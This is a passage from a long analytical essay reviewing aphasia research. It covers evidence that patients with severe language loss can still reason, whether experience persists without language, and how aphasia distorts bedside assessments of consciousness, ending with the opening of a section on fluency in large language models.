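Ivanova and colleagues used simple line drawings of two people or animals interacting. One drawing shows a policeman arresting a criminal, and its partner shows the criminal arresting the policeman. Because both drawings show the same two people, viewers have to work out who is doing what to whom, then use their knowledge of the world to judge whether that is likely. Sentences use grammar to express who did what to whom, so this task is a good way to look for thinking that depends on language.

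In the scanner, 21 healthy adults judged whether events shown in drawings were plausible, and did the same for sentences describing the same kinds of events. The drawings and sentences moved across the screen, and in a comparison task the participants judged only whether the movement was to the left or right.

The language network responded more strongly when people judged plausibility than when they judged direction, even for drawings. The difference was larger for sentences, but it appeared in all six language areas that the researchers measured. With drawings, people answered correctly about 75% of the time on both tasks and took almost equally long, so difficulty does not explain the difference. This is a clear exception to the pattern in the scans of arithmetic and algebra.

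S.A. and P.R., the two men with global aphasia, then judged the same drawings. In a second task, they saw a drawing with a sentence below it, such as "the cop is arresting a criminal", and had to judge whether the sentence matched the drawing. Twelve healthy people of about their age did each task. Guessing would give 50% correct on either task.

| Task | S.A. | P.R. | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|---|
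| Is the pictured event plausible? | 91.0% | 84.6% | 95.7% |
| Does the sentence match the picture? | 60.8% | 46.4% | 98.3% |

The second row shows that the men no longer had enough grammar to do the first task in words. It also makes the first row easier to interpret, because the men evidently could see what was happening in the drawings and knew what to expect of policemen and criminals, and had trouble only when the information came in a sentence.

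Ivanova and colleagues say that both men performed close to the healthy group, which is more accurate for S.A. than for P.R. The percentages work out to 7 mistakes in 78 drawings for S.A. and 12 for P.R., compared with three or four for the average healthy person. By Crawford and Howell's test, which compares one patient with a small group, a score below about 87% is a significant deficit, and only P.R. scored below that. P.R. could therefore do the task without grammar, but not as well as other people his age.

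### What "recruited but not required" means

Language areas are active when healthy people judge these drawings, but two men who had lost most of their language areas could still judge them. The study's title describes this as "recruited but not required".

The contribution of the language areas is less clear. Ivanova and colleagues suggest that people may partly turn the drawings into words, which gives them another source of information. In ordinary English, "is arresting" follows "cop" far more often than "criminal", so someone who silently described the drawing might notice that the description sounded odd. The researchers think losing this extra source could explain the patients' additional mistakes.

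But they argue that people probably do not describe such drawings to themselves unless a task calls for it. Naming what is in a picture is slow and happens only after a person has recognised what the picture shows. They use this to answer the objection that healthy people rely mainly on language while the patients had developed some other method. The answer is reasonable, but it weakens their own explanation of the activity. If healthy people seldom put the drawings into words, the language areas must have been responding to something else, perhaps the meaning of the event.

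People in the scanner also saw each drawing for a second and a half, while the patients had up to eight seconds. The patients' scores therefore show that a person can judge these events without a working language network, but not as quickly as the people in the scanner did. Language may still help when time is short, though this is less likely because naming is slow.

Finally, the two men's brains may have reorganised in the many years since they lost their language. Ivanova and colleagues reply that this would still show that tissue outside the usual language network can put together the meaning of an event. That is true, but we would still not know what happens in the first weeks after a stroke.

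### Sorting things by one feature

Benn, Ivanova and colleagues (2023) found a different combination in *The language network is not engaged in object categorization*, which returned to the kind of problem Goldstein had posed with his coloured wools. They compared categories whose members have much in common, such as animals, with categories based on one feature, such as yellow things. To see that a lemon and a canary belong together, a person must ignore nearly everything about them except their colour. According to one theory, silently keeping the word "yellow" in mind makes this easier. If so, people who have lost their words should find categories based on one feature especially hard.

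Eleven people, most with moderate aphasia, had no unusual difficulty with single-feature categories. Benn and colleagues then tested five people who could name at most 11 of 60 drawings. As a group, these five had more trouble with single-feature categories than people without aphasia. But two of them, who had named just one and four drawings, sorted single-feature items with 95% and 91% accuracy, well within the normal range.

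In healthy adults, the language areas responded little to either kind of category, and the multiple demand network responded instead. Benn and colleagues therefore suspect that the patients who failed had damage to neighbouring areas that help people ignore irrelevant features. Without the scans, the five patients' results would have looked like modest support for the theory about words.

This evidence concerns naming more than language as a whole. The experimenter read each category aloud, so the patients had to understand a phrase such as "things that are yellow" before they could begin. The two successful patients show that a person who can hardly name anything can still sort by one feature, but not that someone who understands no words could do it.

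### Three kinds of logic problem

In 2026 Kean and colleagues used both methods to study logic. They distinguished induction (working out a general rule from examples) from deduction (drawing a conclusion that must be true if the premises are).

In the induction task, participants saw a list of numbers and what a hidden rule had turned it into. Suppose the list 5, 7 becomes 7, 5, 7. The rule could be "copy the last number to the front" or "write the list backwards, then forwards again, without repeating the middle number". If the next list is 8, 6, 3, the first rule would give 3, 8, 6, 3 and the second would give 3, 6, 8, 6, 3. The participant writes an answer and learns whether it is right. If 3, 6, 8, 6, 3 is right, she can rule out the copying rule and try the other on a new list.

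Other rules were to add 2 to every number or to remove repeated numbers. Each rule could be written as a short computer program. In the scanner, people had eight attempts to find a rule. The researchers then showed them the rule in a diagram and asked them to apply it to two more lists. Both parts involve reading numbers and producing new ones, but only the first involves searching for a rule.

The deduction tests used short arguments, or syllogisms. In an easy one, the rule is that a large block is never yellow, and this block is large, so it isn't yellow. Logicians call this form modus ponens. A harder form, modus tollens, has the same rule followed by "The block is yellow. So, the block is not large." This takes an extra step, because one has to see that if the block were large, it could not be yellow, but it is yellow, so it cannot be large. Half of the arguments used nonwords, as in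 "If the tep is ag".

The third task was matrix reasoning, in which patients chose the figure missing from a grid. For example, the top row might contain an empty circle and a striped circle, and the bottom row an empty triangle and a gap. The correct answer is a striped triangle, but a patient who noticed only one of the two changes might choose an empty triangle or a striped circle. In the scanner, people did a related task, picking the one figure out of four that did not fit.

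### How the language network responded

Twenty-nine healthy adults took part, with 17 to 23 doing each task. A preliminary scan located each person's language areas. The figures below are the responses of those areas, expressed as a percentage change in the signal.

| Comparison | Response to the easier condition | Extra response to the harder condition |
|---|---|---|
| Reading nonwords, then sentences | 0.74 | 1.55 |
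| Applying a number rule, then finding one | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Easy syllogisms, then hard ones | 1.94 | −0.04 |
| Easy patterns, then hard ones | −0.22 | 0.15 |

Only the first two of the extra responses were statistically significant. Finding a number rule raised activity in the language areas, but only about a sixth as much as reading sentences did. The total response while people searched for a rule was about 0.40, less than the response to reading nonsense. Perhaps some people briefly named a rule to themselves, such as "backwards", to remember it. Kean and colleagues accept that words, like digits and diagrams, can help people store the intermediate results of their thinking, and that brief use of language may not show up in a scan.

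The study found no clear difference for the other two tasks. Based on the published significance levels, though, the true difference could be as large as roughly 0.2 for syllogisms and 0.35 for patterns. Both figures are much smaller than the response to sentences, but the one for patterns is larger than the difference found for number rules.

The syllogism results are the hardest to interpret. The language areas responded to all the syllogisms nearly as strongly as to ordinary sentences, because people had to read them. Harder deductions did not increase the response. This is fair evidence that people did not talk themselves through the extra step of modus tollens, since we would expect that to cause some increase. But the language areas could still have contributed to the reasoning if they did so equally for the easy and hard arguments.

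Language areas usually respond less to sentences full of nonwords than to real ones, but in this task they responded about equally to both. Kean and colleagues suggest that people treated "block" and "tep" alike as placeholders, since the meanings did not matter. They may be right, but because the measurement did not show this expected difference, its failure to show another is less convincing.

### What S.A. and G.S. could do

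Kean and colleagues gave number rules and matrices to S.A., now aged 78, and to G.S., a man of 50 who had had a stroke at 48. The patients worked on paper and had up to 14 attempts at each rule. The researchers moved on once a patient had given four correct answers in a row. Four correct lists of digits in a row are unlikely to be guesses, so they are good evidence that the patient had found the rule.

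S.A. solved 19 of 25 rules and G.S. solved 39 of 40. Neither differed significantly from 40 healthy people, who each tried ten rules. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reports that the patients could also explain some of the rules with gestures or sketches. G.S. drew one diagram for reversing a list and another for inserting each number's position after it. This suggests he had these rules clearly in mind and was not just continuing a familiar pattern.

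Kean and colleagues write that S.A. completed three of the four sets of ten rules, which should make 30 rules, but his score of 76% covers only 25. If he failed the other five, he solved 63%. On the other hand, the healthy group had an average age of only 55, according to an earlier summary of the study, *The Language of Thought is not Language* (Kean, Fung and colleagues, 2024). People in their late seventies would have been a fairer comparison for him, and would probably have solved fewer rules.

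G.S. had a graduate degree and had worked in cybersecurity, so rules resembling short programs would have been familiar to him. S.A. left school at 15 and became a police sergeant, so his lower score may be more impressive than G.S.'s.

S.A. and G.S. did even better on the matrix test, scoring 25 and 26 out of 30. By the published norms, which take age into account, S.A. was 2.3 standard deviations above average and G.S. was 1.8 above. Only about one in a hundred people of S.A.'s age would do that well, and about four in a hundred of G.S.'s. These scores make a large hidden loss unlikely, because either man would have needed extraordinary ability to lose much of it and still score near the top.

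In 2021, S.A. also solved all 36 problems on Raven's coloured matrices, and P.R. solved 34. Ten of the 36 are the relational kind on which Baldo and colleagues' aphasic patients averaged 44.1%. P.R. missed only two problems in total, and so must have solved at least eight of those ten. On the harder standard version, S.A. solved 53 of 60 problems, but P.R. solved only 36.

S.A.'s scores may reflect his familiarity with such tests, since he had been doing experiments for decades and most of the people whose scores set the norms had not. G.S. had been aphasic for only two and a half years, so practice is less likely to explain his scores, and his brain had had less time to reorganise.

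### The language they still had

The 2024 summary says both men have global aphasia. That description fits S.A. better than G.S., who could name 47 of 60 pictures in speech or writing. Both men also recognised most of the words in matching tests. The 2026 paper calls their aphasia severe or profound, which is a more cautious description.

Their grammar was very poor, but their scores followed a pattern that the totals don't show. The researchers gave them 80 written reversible sentences, 40 active, such as "The diver splashed the dolphin", and 40 passive, such as "The dolphin was splashed by the diver". Guessing would give 20 out of 40 on each kind.

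| Written sentences | S.A. | G.S. |
|---|---|---|
| Active, out of 40 | 34 | 32 |
| Passive, out of 40 | 12 | 6 |
| Total, out of 80 | 46 | 38 |

Guessing would not produce 32 right answers on active sentences and 34 wrong answers on passive ones, though it could explain the totals. Both men seem to have assumed that the first person mentioned in a sentence did the action, which is right for active sentences and wrong for passive ones. They had therefore kept a crude rule about word order, but apparently not enough grammar to use "was" and "by". Each man also scored above chance on one of two tests of judging whether sentences were grammatical.

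It is hard to see how "the first one did it" could help anyone discover that a list has been mirrored. The words the patients still knew are a more serious complication, because Baldo and colleagues hold that people reason with the help of meaningful words, not grammar, and G.S. knew plenty of words. The patients are therefore strong evidence that adults can solve these problems without much grammar, but weaker evidence that they can do so without words. The scans partly make up for this, because the language network handles word meanings as well as grammar and still responded only weakly while healthy people searched for rules.

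### Does deduction need language?

Kean and colleagues conclude that adults neither use nor need language for inductive or deductive reasoning. They can support both claims for induction, because healthy people and patients worked on the same rules. Their evidence that deduction does not need language is much weaker. The patients never did the syllogisms, because they could not have read them, so this claim depends on the patients' matrix scores.

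The 2024 summary describes matrix reasoning as a test of deduction, but the 2026 paper says it calls for both induction, to guess the rules, and deduction, to eliminate wrong answers. A person who is good at induction might therefore do well on matrices with fairly little deduction.

The scans are a further reason not to use matrices as a substitute for syllogisms. Number rules and matrices both strongly activated the multiple demand network, but harder syllogisms instead activated a separate set of frontal and parietal areas. The researchers treat this as evidence that there are several kinds of reasoning. If matrices and syllogisms depend on different parts of the brain, a patient's success on matrices is weak evidence that he could do syllogisms.

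Magnetic stimulation can help here because it briefly disrupts a small area of the brain in healthy people, who can still read. Kean and colleagues cite one such experiment as agreeing with their results. In it, stimulation could disrupt either language or logical reasoning without affecting the other. This is direct evidence about deduction, although briefly disrupting one small area is very different from losing most of the language network.

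A nonverbal test of pure deduction would be better, and Kean and colleagues call for one. Studies of young children suggest a design. A patient might watch the examiner hide a ball in one of two cups, A or B, without seeing which, and then see that A is empty. If he points to B, he has reasoned that the ball is in A or B, is not in A, and so must be in B. Developmental psychologists disagree about whether infants can reason this way before they talk, but an examiner could explain the task to S.A. without using sentences.

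The researchers became somewhat more cautious. In the summary of their 2025 preprint, they wrote that the results "establish" that language does not underpin logical inference. In the published version, they wrote that the results "suggest" this, "at least in mature brains". The title still says that the language of thought is not natural language. Even if that is right, the study does not show that people think in any kind of language. Kean and colleagues list other possibilities, including mental models, in which a person pictures the situation the premises describe and checks whether the conclusion holds in it.

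### Six people

The evidence that adults can reason with very little grammar comes from only a few patients. The main experiments on causes, beliefs, arithmetic, events and logic tested the following people.

| What the patients did | Patients |
|---|---|
| Work out causes, arrange stories, infer false beliefs (2000) | S.A. |
| The same abilities in a second patient | M.R. |
| Do sums, including sums with brackets (2005) | S.A., S.O., P.R. |
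| Infer false beliefs about beliefs (2006) | PH |
| Judge whether pictured events are plausible (2021) | S.A., P.R. |
| Find number rules, complete matrices (2026) | S.A., G.S. |

That makes six people, and S.A. took part in four of the six studies. Rosemary Varley helped run all the studies except the one on PH. Kean and colleagues thank S.A. for contributing to neuroscience over more than three decades. There are other candidates, such as Henry, the man with global aphasia who scored 31 out of 36 on Raven's matrices after training, but researchers have tested them on far fewer kinds of reasoning.

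No finding depends on S.A. alone, since at least one other patient could do each kind of task. But the other patients provide weaker evidence in some respects, because P.R. scored significantly lower than healthy people on the events task, S.O. could still tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and G.S. could name most pictures.

Repeated testing showed that S.A. kept all these abilities together while losing nearly all his grammar. If six patients had each passed one test, each might have kept one ability by luck. But researchers had good reason to return to S.A. because he had done well before, so his later successes are weak evidence of what other patients can do. His brain might also have been unusual before his illness, with language more separate from reasoning than in most people.

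The separation between language and reasoning in S.A. is probably not a peculiarity of his brain, and the scans are the best evidence for this. When the 17 healthy adults looked for number rules and solved harder matrices, their language areas responded little or not at all. The scans don't show how many people with severe aphasia reason as well as S.A. does, because that depends on how much other tissue a stroke destroys.

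## What the evidence shows about experience without language

S.A. can find the rule behind a list of numbers, but we can't tell from his score whether he experiences anything while doing it. Some writers on consciousness have used aphasia to argue that people can have experiences without language. Others have cited the same kind of patient to argue that people who lose their inner speech lose much of their self-awareness.

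### Donald and Damasio

The cognitive neuroscientist Merlin Donald brought Brother John into this debate in *Origins of the Modern Mind* (1991), a book about how the human mind evolved. Donald argued that our ancestors went through a long stage in which they could gesture, imitate and practise skills but could not yet talk. Nobody can examine such an ancestor, but Brother John had found himself a hotel room by gesture while he could neither speak nor understand speech. Donald took this as a sign that an older kind of mind still works in modern people when language fails.

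The case supports Donald's view of modern people better than his view of their ancestors. Brother John had used language for decades, and he relied on what he knew about passports and menus. An ancestor who had never spoken would have had no such knowledge.

The neurologist Antonio Damasio used global aphasia to argue that language does not produce core consciousness. In *The feeling of what happens*, Damasio (1999) distinguishes core consciousness from extended consciousness. Core consciousness is the sense, here and now, that it is you who are seeing the page or feeling the pain. Extended consciousness adds a remembered past and an expected future. According to Time, he thinks we share the core kind with other intelligent animals, such as dogs. If language produced core consciousness, people with global aphasia should have lost it or have it only dimly. Damasio held that they keep it, because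 they stay awake and attentive, act with a purpose and show emotions that suit the situation.

In a 2026 Nautilus interview, *Does Consciousness Require a Body?*, he offers a reason for this. He says that consciousness comes from feelings about the state of one's own body, such as hunger and thirst. Signals from the heart, lungs and gut reach the brainstem, at the base of the brain, and he says that every patient he has studied with a complete loss of consciousness had damage there. The strokes that cause aphasia mostly destroy tissue much higher up, on the left side, so on his theory a person with global aphasia should feel hunger as before.

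Damasio doesn't say in the interview how many patients he means, and he accepts that large enough injuries to the cortex, the brain's outer layer, impair consciousness too. He says most of his colleagues link consciousness to the brain's most advanced regions. Francis Crick, for example, was sure it had to come from the cortex. But a person with aphasia usually keeps most of her cortex, so Crick's view doesn't imply that she feels nothing.

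### The argument step by step

Neither Donald's argument nor Damasio's depends on the theory about the brainstem. Both come down to something like this:

1. Some people have been without working language for hours or longer.
2. They had experiences during that time.
3. If a person has experiences while she lacks something, experience does not require that thing.
4. So experience does not require working language.

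The third premise depends heavily on how we describe what the person lacks, even though it looks too obvious to need testing. A diver who holds her breath for two minutes shows that staying alive doesn't require breathing at every moment, but she doesn't show that people can live without lungs. "Experience needs language" can likewise mean that it needs words in use at the time, a working capacity for language, or a language that the person once learned.

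Aphasia is strong evidence against the first reading, on which a person has an experience only while she is putting it into words, at least silently. Brother John could look at a television set and know what it was without finding the word, even in his head. He might have been saying other words to himself, but he would have had to keep doing so for hours in which he could hardly produce any, even silently. The loss of language doesn't have to be complete to count against this reading, because a person who still has some words but has an experience without using them is already a counterexample.

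On the second reading, a person must still be able to use language, even if she isn't using it at the moment. The evidence is then weaker the more language a person has kept, so the first premise becomes the weak point. Global aphasia is seldom a complete loss of language. Majerus, Bruno and colleagues (2009), in *The problem of aphasia in the assessment of consciousness*, report that about a quarter of people with aphasia have the global form early on, but only a few percent still have it after 18 months. Most people with lasting aphasia still understand common words and simple sentences.

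A diagnosis of global aphasia is not enough to show that a patient is without language. In *Impact of Aphasia on Consciousness Assessment*, Schnakers, Bessou and colleagues (2014) examined 11 people with global aphasia. Six could accurately answer yes/no questions such as "Am I clapping my hands right now?", in words or by gesture.

The best cases have different weaknesses. At the worst point of a spell, Brother John could not tell French from a foreign language, which is about as deep a loss as anyone has documented in a person who could later describe it. But his language came back within hours, so the seizure had blocked it without destroying it, and he could be said to resemble the diver. S.A. has been without most of his grammar for decades, so that comparison doesn't fit him, but he still recognises many words and can't tell us what he feels. Brother John is a strong counterexample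 if "working capacity" means being able to use language when one wants to, but nobody has found a clear counterexample if it means having any trace of language left in the brain.

The right side of the brain usually keeps some language when the left side is damaged, which makes this harder to settle. E.C. regained some speech after surgeons had removed his entire left hemisphere. So one could always argue that the language remaining on the right keeps the patient conscious. But then very little language would have to be enough. At the peak of a spell, Brother John could not recognise his own language, whatever his right hemisphere could still do. If he had enough language for consciousness, then a dog that sits when told to probably does too, and the claim that consciousness requires language no longer explains much about what makes human beings special.

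On the third reading, a person need only have learned a language at some time. Aphasia provides hardly any evidence about this, because everyone with aphasia has learned one. Followers of the psychologist Julian Jaynes, who held that people acquire consciousness through language, defend a claim of this kind. The neuroscientist John Smythies objected that patients with aphasia stay conscious. The Julian Jaynes Society's *Critiques & Responses Part 3* replies that such patients "have already learned language and thus developed consciousness". This is a fair reply, but the page understates how severe aphasia can be when it says that patients often lose only the ability to speak or write, since some also lose most of their ability to understand language.

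But the Jaynesians use "consciousness" to mean something narrower than experience, an inner space in which people can look at their own thoughts. A child may well need language to develop this space and still feel hunger before she has it. To test whether experience itself depends on learning a language, we would need evidence from infants, animals, or people like Chelsea, who reached adulthood without one. Damasio considers all mammals and birds conscious, and if he is right about even one of them, the third claim is false. But he bases his view on nervous systems and bodies, and his reasons don't depend on evidence from aphasia.

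### Whether the patients felt anything

The second premise is that patients had experiences while their language was gone. We can't directly observe anyone else's experiences, so we usually go by what people do and say. While a person's aphasia is severe, we can go only by what they do.

Behaviour can mislead us about what a person consciously experiences. Arbib (2016), in *How Language Evolution Reshaped Human Consciousness*, cites blindsight, in which the brain uses visual information to guide action without conscious sight. A person with damage to the visual areas may point correctly to a light yet insist that he saw nothing. We know he didn't see it only because he can tell us. If a man with global aphasia pointed to the same light, we couldn't ask him whether he had seen it.

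Damasio describes a man who stopped mid-sentence while they were talking and went blank. After a few seconds the man picked up a cup of coffee and drank from it, touched a vase, stood up and walked slowly to the door, and he did not answer when Damasio called his name. Then he looked perplexed and said "What?" He had had an absence seizure, which briefly suspends consciousness, followed by an automatism, a period in which people do simple things that they don't remember later. So a person can apparently drink from a cup without being conscious of it.

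Damasio thinks an observer can tell such episodes from ordinary conscious behaviour. The person responds to whatever object comes next and has no larger purpose. He can't say who he is, and his face shows no emotion. The episode typically ends within seconds or a few minutes. Brother John, by contrast, looked for a second hotel when the first had no room. He wept over his isolation, and he remembered his spells, which could last for hours. If he was acting automatically, his automatism was unlike those neurologists know.

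Some of these signs are more reliable than others. Damasio accepts that things we are not conscious of can set off emotions, so a patient's tears are good evidence of sadness but not proof. A blank face is even weaker evidence that a patient feels nothing, because people can feel a great deal without showing it. Damasio also allows that a person in an automatism may have the dimmest form of core consciousness, so even his example of unconscious action may involve some experience.

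His patient L shows why we cannot infer what a person is experiencing from silence alone. A stroke had damaged the inner and upper parts of both her frontal lobes, and for most of the next six months she lay still and hardly spoke, apart from occasionally saying her name. This condition is called akinetic mutism. When L began to answer questions, she said that she had not been afraid or anxious and had not wanted to communicate. She remembered no particular experience from those months. Tinna Phillips had also lost her speech for months, but she remembered crying inside because she could not communicate.

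L may have had experiences that her brain failed to store, so her report doesn't prove that she had none. But the contrast with Phillips is what we would expect if aphasia removes the means of expressing experience and akinetic mutism removes much of the experience itself. L's damage was in the cortex on both sides, so injuries outside the brainstem can also have this effect.

The most detailed evidence comes only after language returns, so a sceptic can object that Brother John's brain may have recorded events without consciousness, and that he first became conscious of them when he recalled them in words. Nothing he said afterwards could rule this out. But the same suspicion applies to anyone's memory of yesterday, and we don't usually conclude that people were unconscious yesterday. To make it a special problem for aphasia, the sceptic has to assume that language turned the recording into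 an experience, which is the point in dispute. Brother John's behaviour during his spells also fits his later account of them. For instance, he turned on the radio to find out whether he could understand it yet, which suggests he had noticed that he couldn't.

S.A. may never give a later report of his experience, but an examiner could try to get a report that doesn't require sentences. She could flash a very faint light on the left or right of a screen and have him point to the side it was on. He would then put down one card if he had seen the light and another if he had only guessed. A man with blindsight would point correctly but keep choosing the card for guessing. If S.A. chose the card for seeing when the light was brighter and the card for guessing when there was no light, that would be decent evidence that he was reporting what he saw. Teaching him the cards would take patience, but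 he did learn the meaning of cards marked "think" and "really".

Until someone does this, the case for S.A.'s experience rests on his similarity to other people. His brain resembles theirs outside the damaged areas, he acts on his own initiative, and he resembles recovered patients who say they were conscious. Anyone who denies that he has experiences would have to explain why losing grammar should stop a person from feeling a toothache.

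### Inner speech and self-awareness

Jill Bolte Taylor's stroke is compatible with this evidence, even if Morin is right that she suffered a general loss of self-awareness when her inner speech stopped. In a summary of his evidence, Morin writes that inner speech "plays a fundamental role in consciousness (self-awareness)", as if consciousness and self-awareness were the same thing. But a toothache hurts whether or not the sufferer reflects on herself. Taylor could have reflected much less and still felt as much as ever. She describes months of silence in which she experienced bliss.

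Morin's summary includes one claim about experience itself, citing work by Ojemann from 1986, which is that conscious experience and inner speech return together as patients recover from damage to the cortex. If they do, one may depend on the other, or a general recovery of the brain could bring back both. It is also hard to see how anyone could have dated the return of experience in patients who were unable to talk about it. If we rely on patients' reports, experience will seem to return at about the same time as speech, even if it was present earlier.

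The summary also cites Moss, the psychologist who lost his inner speech after a stroke, but as evidence about self-awareness, not experience. It also cites studies in which healthy people who score higher on measures of self-awareness report more inner speech. This correlation makes it plausible that people reflect on themselves partly by talking to themselves, but it can't show that inner speech is necessary for self-reflection.

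*Self-awareness without inner speech* (2009), a reply to Morin, objects that Taylor lost only some kinds of self-awareness, and that she describes being aware of herself when her inner speech was gone. According to the published introduction to her talk *Stroke of Insight* (2008), she also studied and remembered each stage as her speech, movement and understanding failed. Studying her own stroke as it happened took considerable self-awareness, but at that stage she may still have had some inner speech to do it with.

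Definitions account for part of the disagreement. Morin (2009), in the encyclopedia entry *Inner Speech and Consciousness*, defines self-awareness as awareness of external and internal stimuli that includes a sense of self. Someone who notices that her mind has gone silent is aware of something internal, and aware that the mind is hers. By this definition, Taylor kept some self-awareness even when her symptoms were at their worst, though she seems to have lost her running commentary on who she was and what she had to do next.

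Morin also concedes, on the website Understanding Consciousness & The Brain, that self-awareness may be possible without language, and that you probably don't need to say your own name to recognise your face on a screen. He had reviewed brain scans of people thinking about themselves and found activity in a left frontal area linked to inner speech in almost 60% of the studies. That is a substantial share, as he says, but researchers found no such activity in the other 40% or so.

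So Damasio and Morin can both be largely right. Core consciousness may survive aphasia while some people spend much less time thinking about their past, their future and their character. This loss isn't universal, since during a spell Brother John could still worry that nobody had told the janitor he was leaving. It also doesn't affect the conclusion that experience can continue without working language, because a person who feels but seldom reflects is still having experiences.

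### Aphasia in tests of consciousness

Doctors face a similar problem when a patient opens her eyes after a coma. If she does not respond to "squeeze my hand", she may be unconscious, or she may be conscious but not understand. If she is awake but shows no sign of awareness, doctors diagnose a vegetative state, also called unresponsive wakefulness. If she shows definite but intermittent signs, such as following a moving mirror with her eyes, they diagnose a minimally conscious state. Aubinet, Gillet and Regnier (2025), in *Disorders of Consciousness, Language and Communication Following Severe Brain Injury*, point out that this diagnosis affects treatment, pain relief and end-of-life decisions, and that all the standard bedside scales include spoken instructions.

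Majerus and colleagues drew attention to the risk in 2009 but had no error rate to report. As a simple check, they recommended giving the scales to people with aphasia who were known to be conscious, because any points those people lost could not be due to unconsciousness.

Schnakers and colleagues did this with 24 people who had had strokes between a few days and about 16 weeks earlier. None had been in a coma, and none had a disorder of consciousness when tested. Speech therapists gave each of them the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised once, which has six parts and a maximum score of 23. To count as having emerged from the minimally conscious state, a patient must either answer simple yes/no questions accurately or show how to use familiar objects, such as a cup and a brush.

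Eighteen of the 24 got full marks. The other six all had global aphasia, and three of them would have received a diagnosis of minimally conscious state:

| | Man, 58 | Man, 54 | Woman, 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing (of 4) | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Vision (of 5) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Movement (of 6) | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Speech and mouth movement (of 3) | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Communication (of 2) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Arousal (of 3) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
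| Total (of 23) | 17 | 16 | 18 |

Even the arousal score depends on language. All three kept their eyes open throughout, but the last point requires consistent responses to spoken prompts. The hearing and vision scores are high because those parts use short commands, such as "close your eyes" or "look at the cup", which people with global aphasia can often follow.

The error rate was therefore three in 11 (27%) for global aphasia and zero in 13 for the other types. With so few patients, the true rate for global aphasia could be from about 6% to 61%. Six of the 11 patients with global aphasia scored below 23, but three of those six would still have received the right diagnosis. Aubinet and colleagues write that half of the patients with global aphasia were misdiagnosed, which is close to the share who scored below 23.

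Aphasia may not explain all three errors. Schnakers and colleagues did not test for apraxia, which can also stop a person from showing how to use a brush. They argue that apraxia can't be the whole explanation, because the same patients failed the yes/no questions. But a patient with both disorders could fail one item because of apraxia and the other because of aphasia. Their comparison of individual items is also unreliable. They report a chi-square statistic of 200 for object use, but with 11 patients it can't exceed 11. They seem to have treated percentages as numbers of people. They suggest that a total of 16 or 17 might alert doctors to hidden aphasia, but doctors using that rule would have missed the woman who scored 18.

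The study shows that aphasia can make a fully conscious person seem minimally conscious. It doesn't show that aphasia alone can make a patient seem to be in a vegetative state, since she would also have to fail to follow the mirror, locate a pain or scratch her nose. At the worst of a spell, Brother John would have failed almost every spoken item, but an examiner who watched him build things out of cigarette boxes would not have doubted that he was conscious. The risk of misjudging a patient's consciousness is greater when the patient is also paralysed, or when doctors rely on a few spoken commands instead of a full assessment scale.

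The recent paper *Residual Language Abilities Correlate With Diagnosis and Prognosis* cites research with a much higher figure, in which bedside examination may wrongly classify up to 40% of non-communicating patients as vegetative. That figure covers errors from every cause, and nobody knows how many are due to aphasia.

Patients can be diagnosed as less conscious because they have lost language. Doctors divide the minimally conscious state into "plus", for patients who show some language, and "minus", for those who don't. Aubinet and colleagues review scans in which the plus patients had more activity in the language network than the minus patients, but no clear difference in the regions usually associated with consciousness. A "minus" patient may therefore be just as conscious as a "plus" patient, but less able to understand or speak.

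### Looking for hidden aphasia

Brain scans can help, but they don't remove the difficulty of testing patients who don't understand instructions. In some scanning tests, researchers ask an unresponsive patient to imagine making a movement and look for the resulting brain activity. A patient who doesn't understand the request will fail this test, just as she did at the bedside.

Other scans measure how much glucose the brain uses at rest and don't require the patient's cooperation. Majerus and colleagues compared 36 minimally conscious patients with 40 healthy people and found low glucose use in the language areas of every patient, whatever the injury, so the measure could not show which patients had aphasia. They think the low use may partly reflect a lack of spontaneous inner speech.

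Electrical recordings from the scalp give further evidence of whether the brain is processing meaning. Healthy people's brains produce a characteristic wave about 400 milliseconds after a word that makes no sense in its sentence, such as "door" in "The cat chased the door". In a study that Majerus and colleagues cite, 67 of 74 minimally conscious patients showed this response to absurd sentences, but only 5 of 46 vegetative patients did. *Residual Language Abilities Correlate With Diagnosis and Prognosis* likewise links better language processing to more favourable diagnoses and outcomes. A severe injury can damage both language and consciousness, so these links don't show that consciousness needs language. Seven of the minimally conscious patients showed signs of consciousness without the wave.

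Some of the most useful precautions take little effort. Majerus and colleagues advise examiners to repeat each command, keep it short, and try it in writing if the patient does not respond to speech. "Raise your arm" is better than "May I ask you to raise your arm?" If the patient responds to neither speech nor writing, the examiner should make the movement herself and invite the patient to copy it. Copying isn't conclusive, because some people with frontal damage imitate others without intending to.

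Testing a patient's comprehension through a different sense can give a very different result. Majerus and colleagues describe a 53-year-old man with locked-in syndrome, in which a person is conscious but can move little except the eyes. He answered complicated spoken questions poorly but had little difficulty with written ones. A scan showed none of the expected response to speech in his auditory areas, so his brain injury had probably made him deaf. His language was intact, but an examiner who only spoke to him could easily have underestimated it.

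Aubinet and colleagues describe the Brief Evaluation of Receptive Aphasia, a test for patients who can hold their gaze on something. The patient hears a word or sentence and looks at one of two pictures. The 30 items test speech sounds, word meanings and grammar separately. The developers first gave the test to 52 conscious people with aphasia to check that it detected language problems, and then to four people who had been in a coma. All four could take it, and they had the most trouble with grammar.

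## What the separation implies for fluent language models, 2023 to 2026

People like S.A. can reason with very little language. Large language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, produce fluent language, but it is unclear how much else comes with it. These models are neural networks that learn from an enormous amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Until a few years ago, only people could hold a fluent conversation, so the evidence about fluency without good reasoning came from people.

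### Fluent speakers who reason poorly

In Wernicke's aphasia, speech can stay fluent after losing most of its content, so fluency is an unreliable sign even of good language. But the condition is a disorder of language, so it can't show what happens to thought when language is intact.

Fedorenko and colleagues look for cases in which language is closer to normal. Besides Williams syndrome, they cite Down syndrome, another genetic condition that causes intellectual disability. They accept that people with these conditions may have subtle problems with language. People with an intellectual disability also still think and reason about a great deal, such as what their friends want or what will happen if they miss the bus, though they have trouble with harder problems.

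Fedorenko and colleagues also write that schizophrenia impairs thinking but spares language. This example is less clear because disorganised speech is a diagnostic symptom of schizophrenia, and it is hard to say whether it comes from a problem with language or with thought. Better evidence comes from adults with the opposite pattern to S.A., who lost the ability to reason well after a brain injury but kept full command of language.

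*Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) also cites semantic dementia, a degenerative disease in which people can still speak but lose their knowledge of the world. A patient may no longer know that pumpkins are usually orange. She fails even when tested with pictures, so the problem is not just finding the word. But a person who no longer knows what a pumpkin is can hardly use the word "pumpkin" normally, so she has lost some of her language too.

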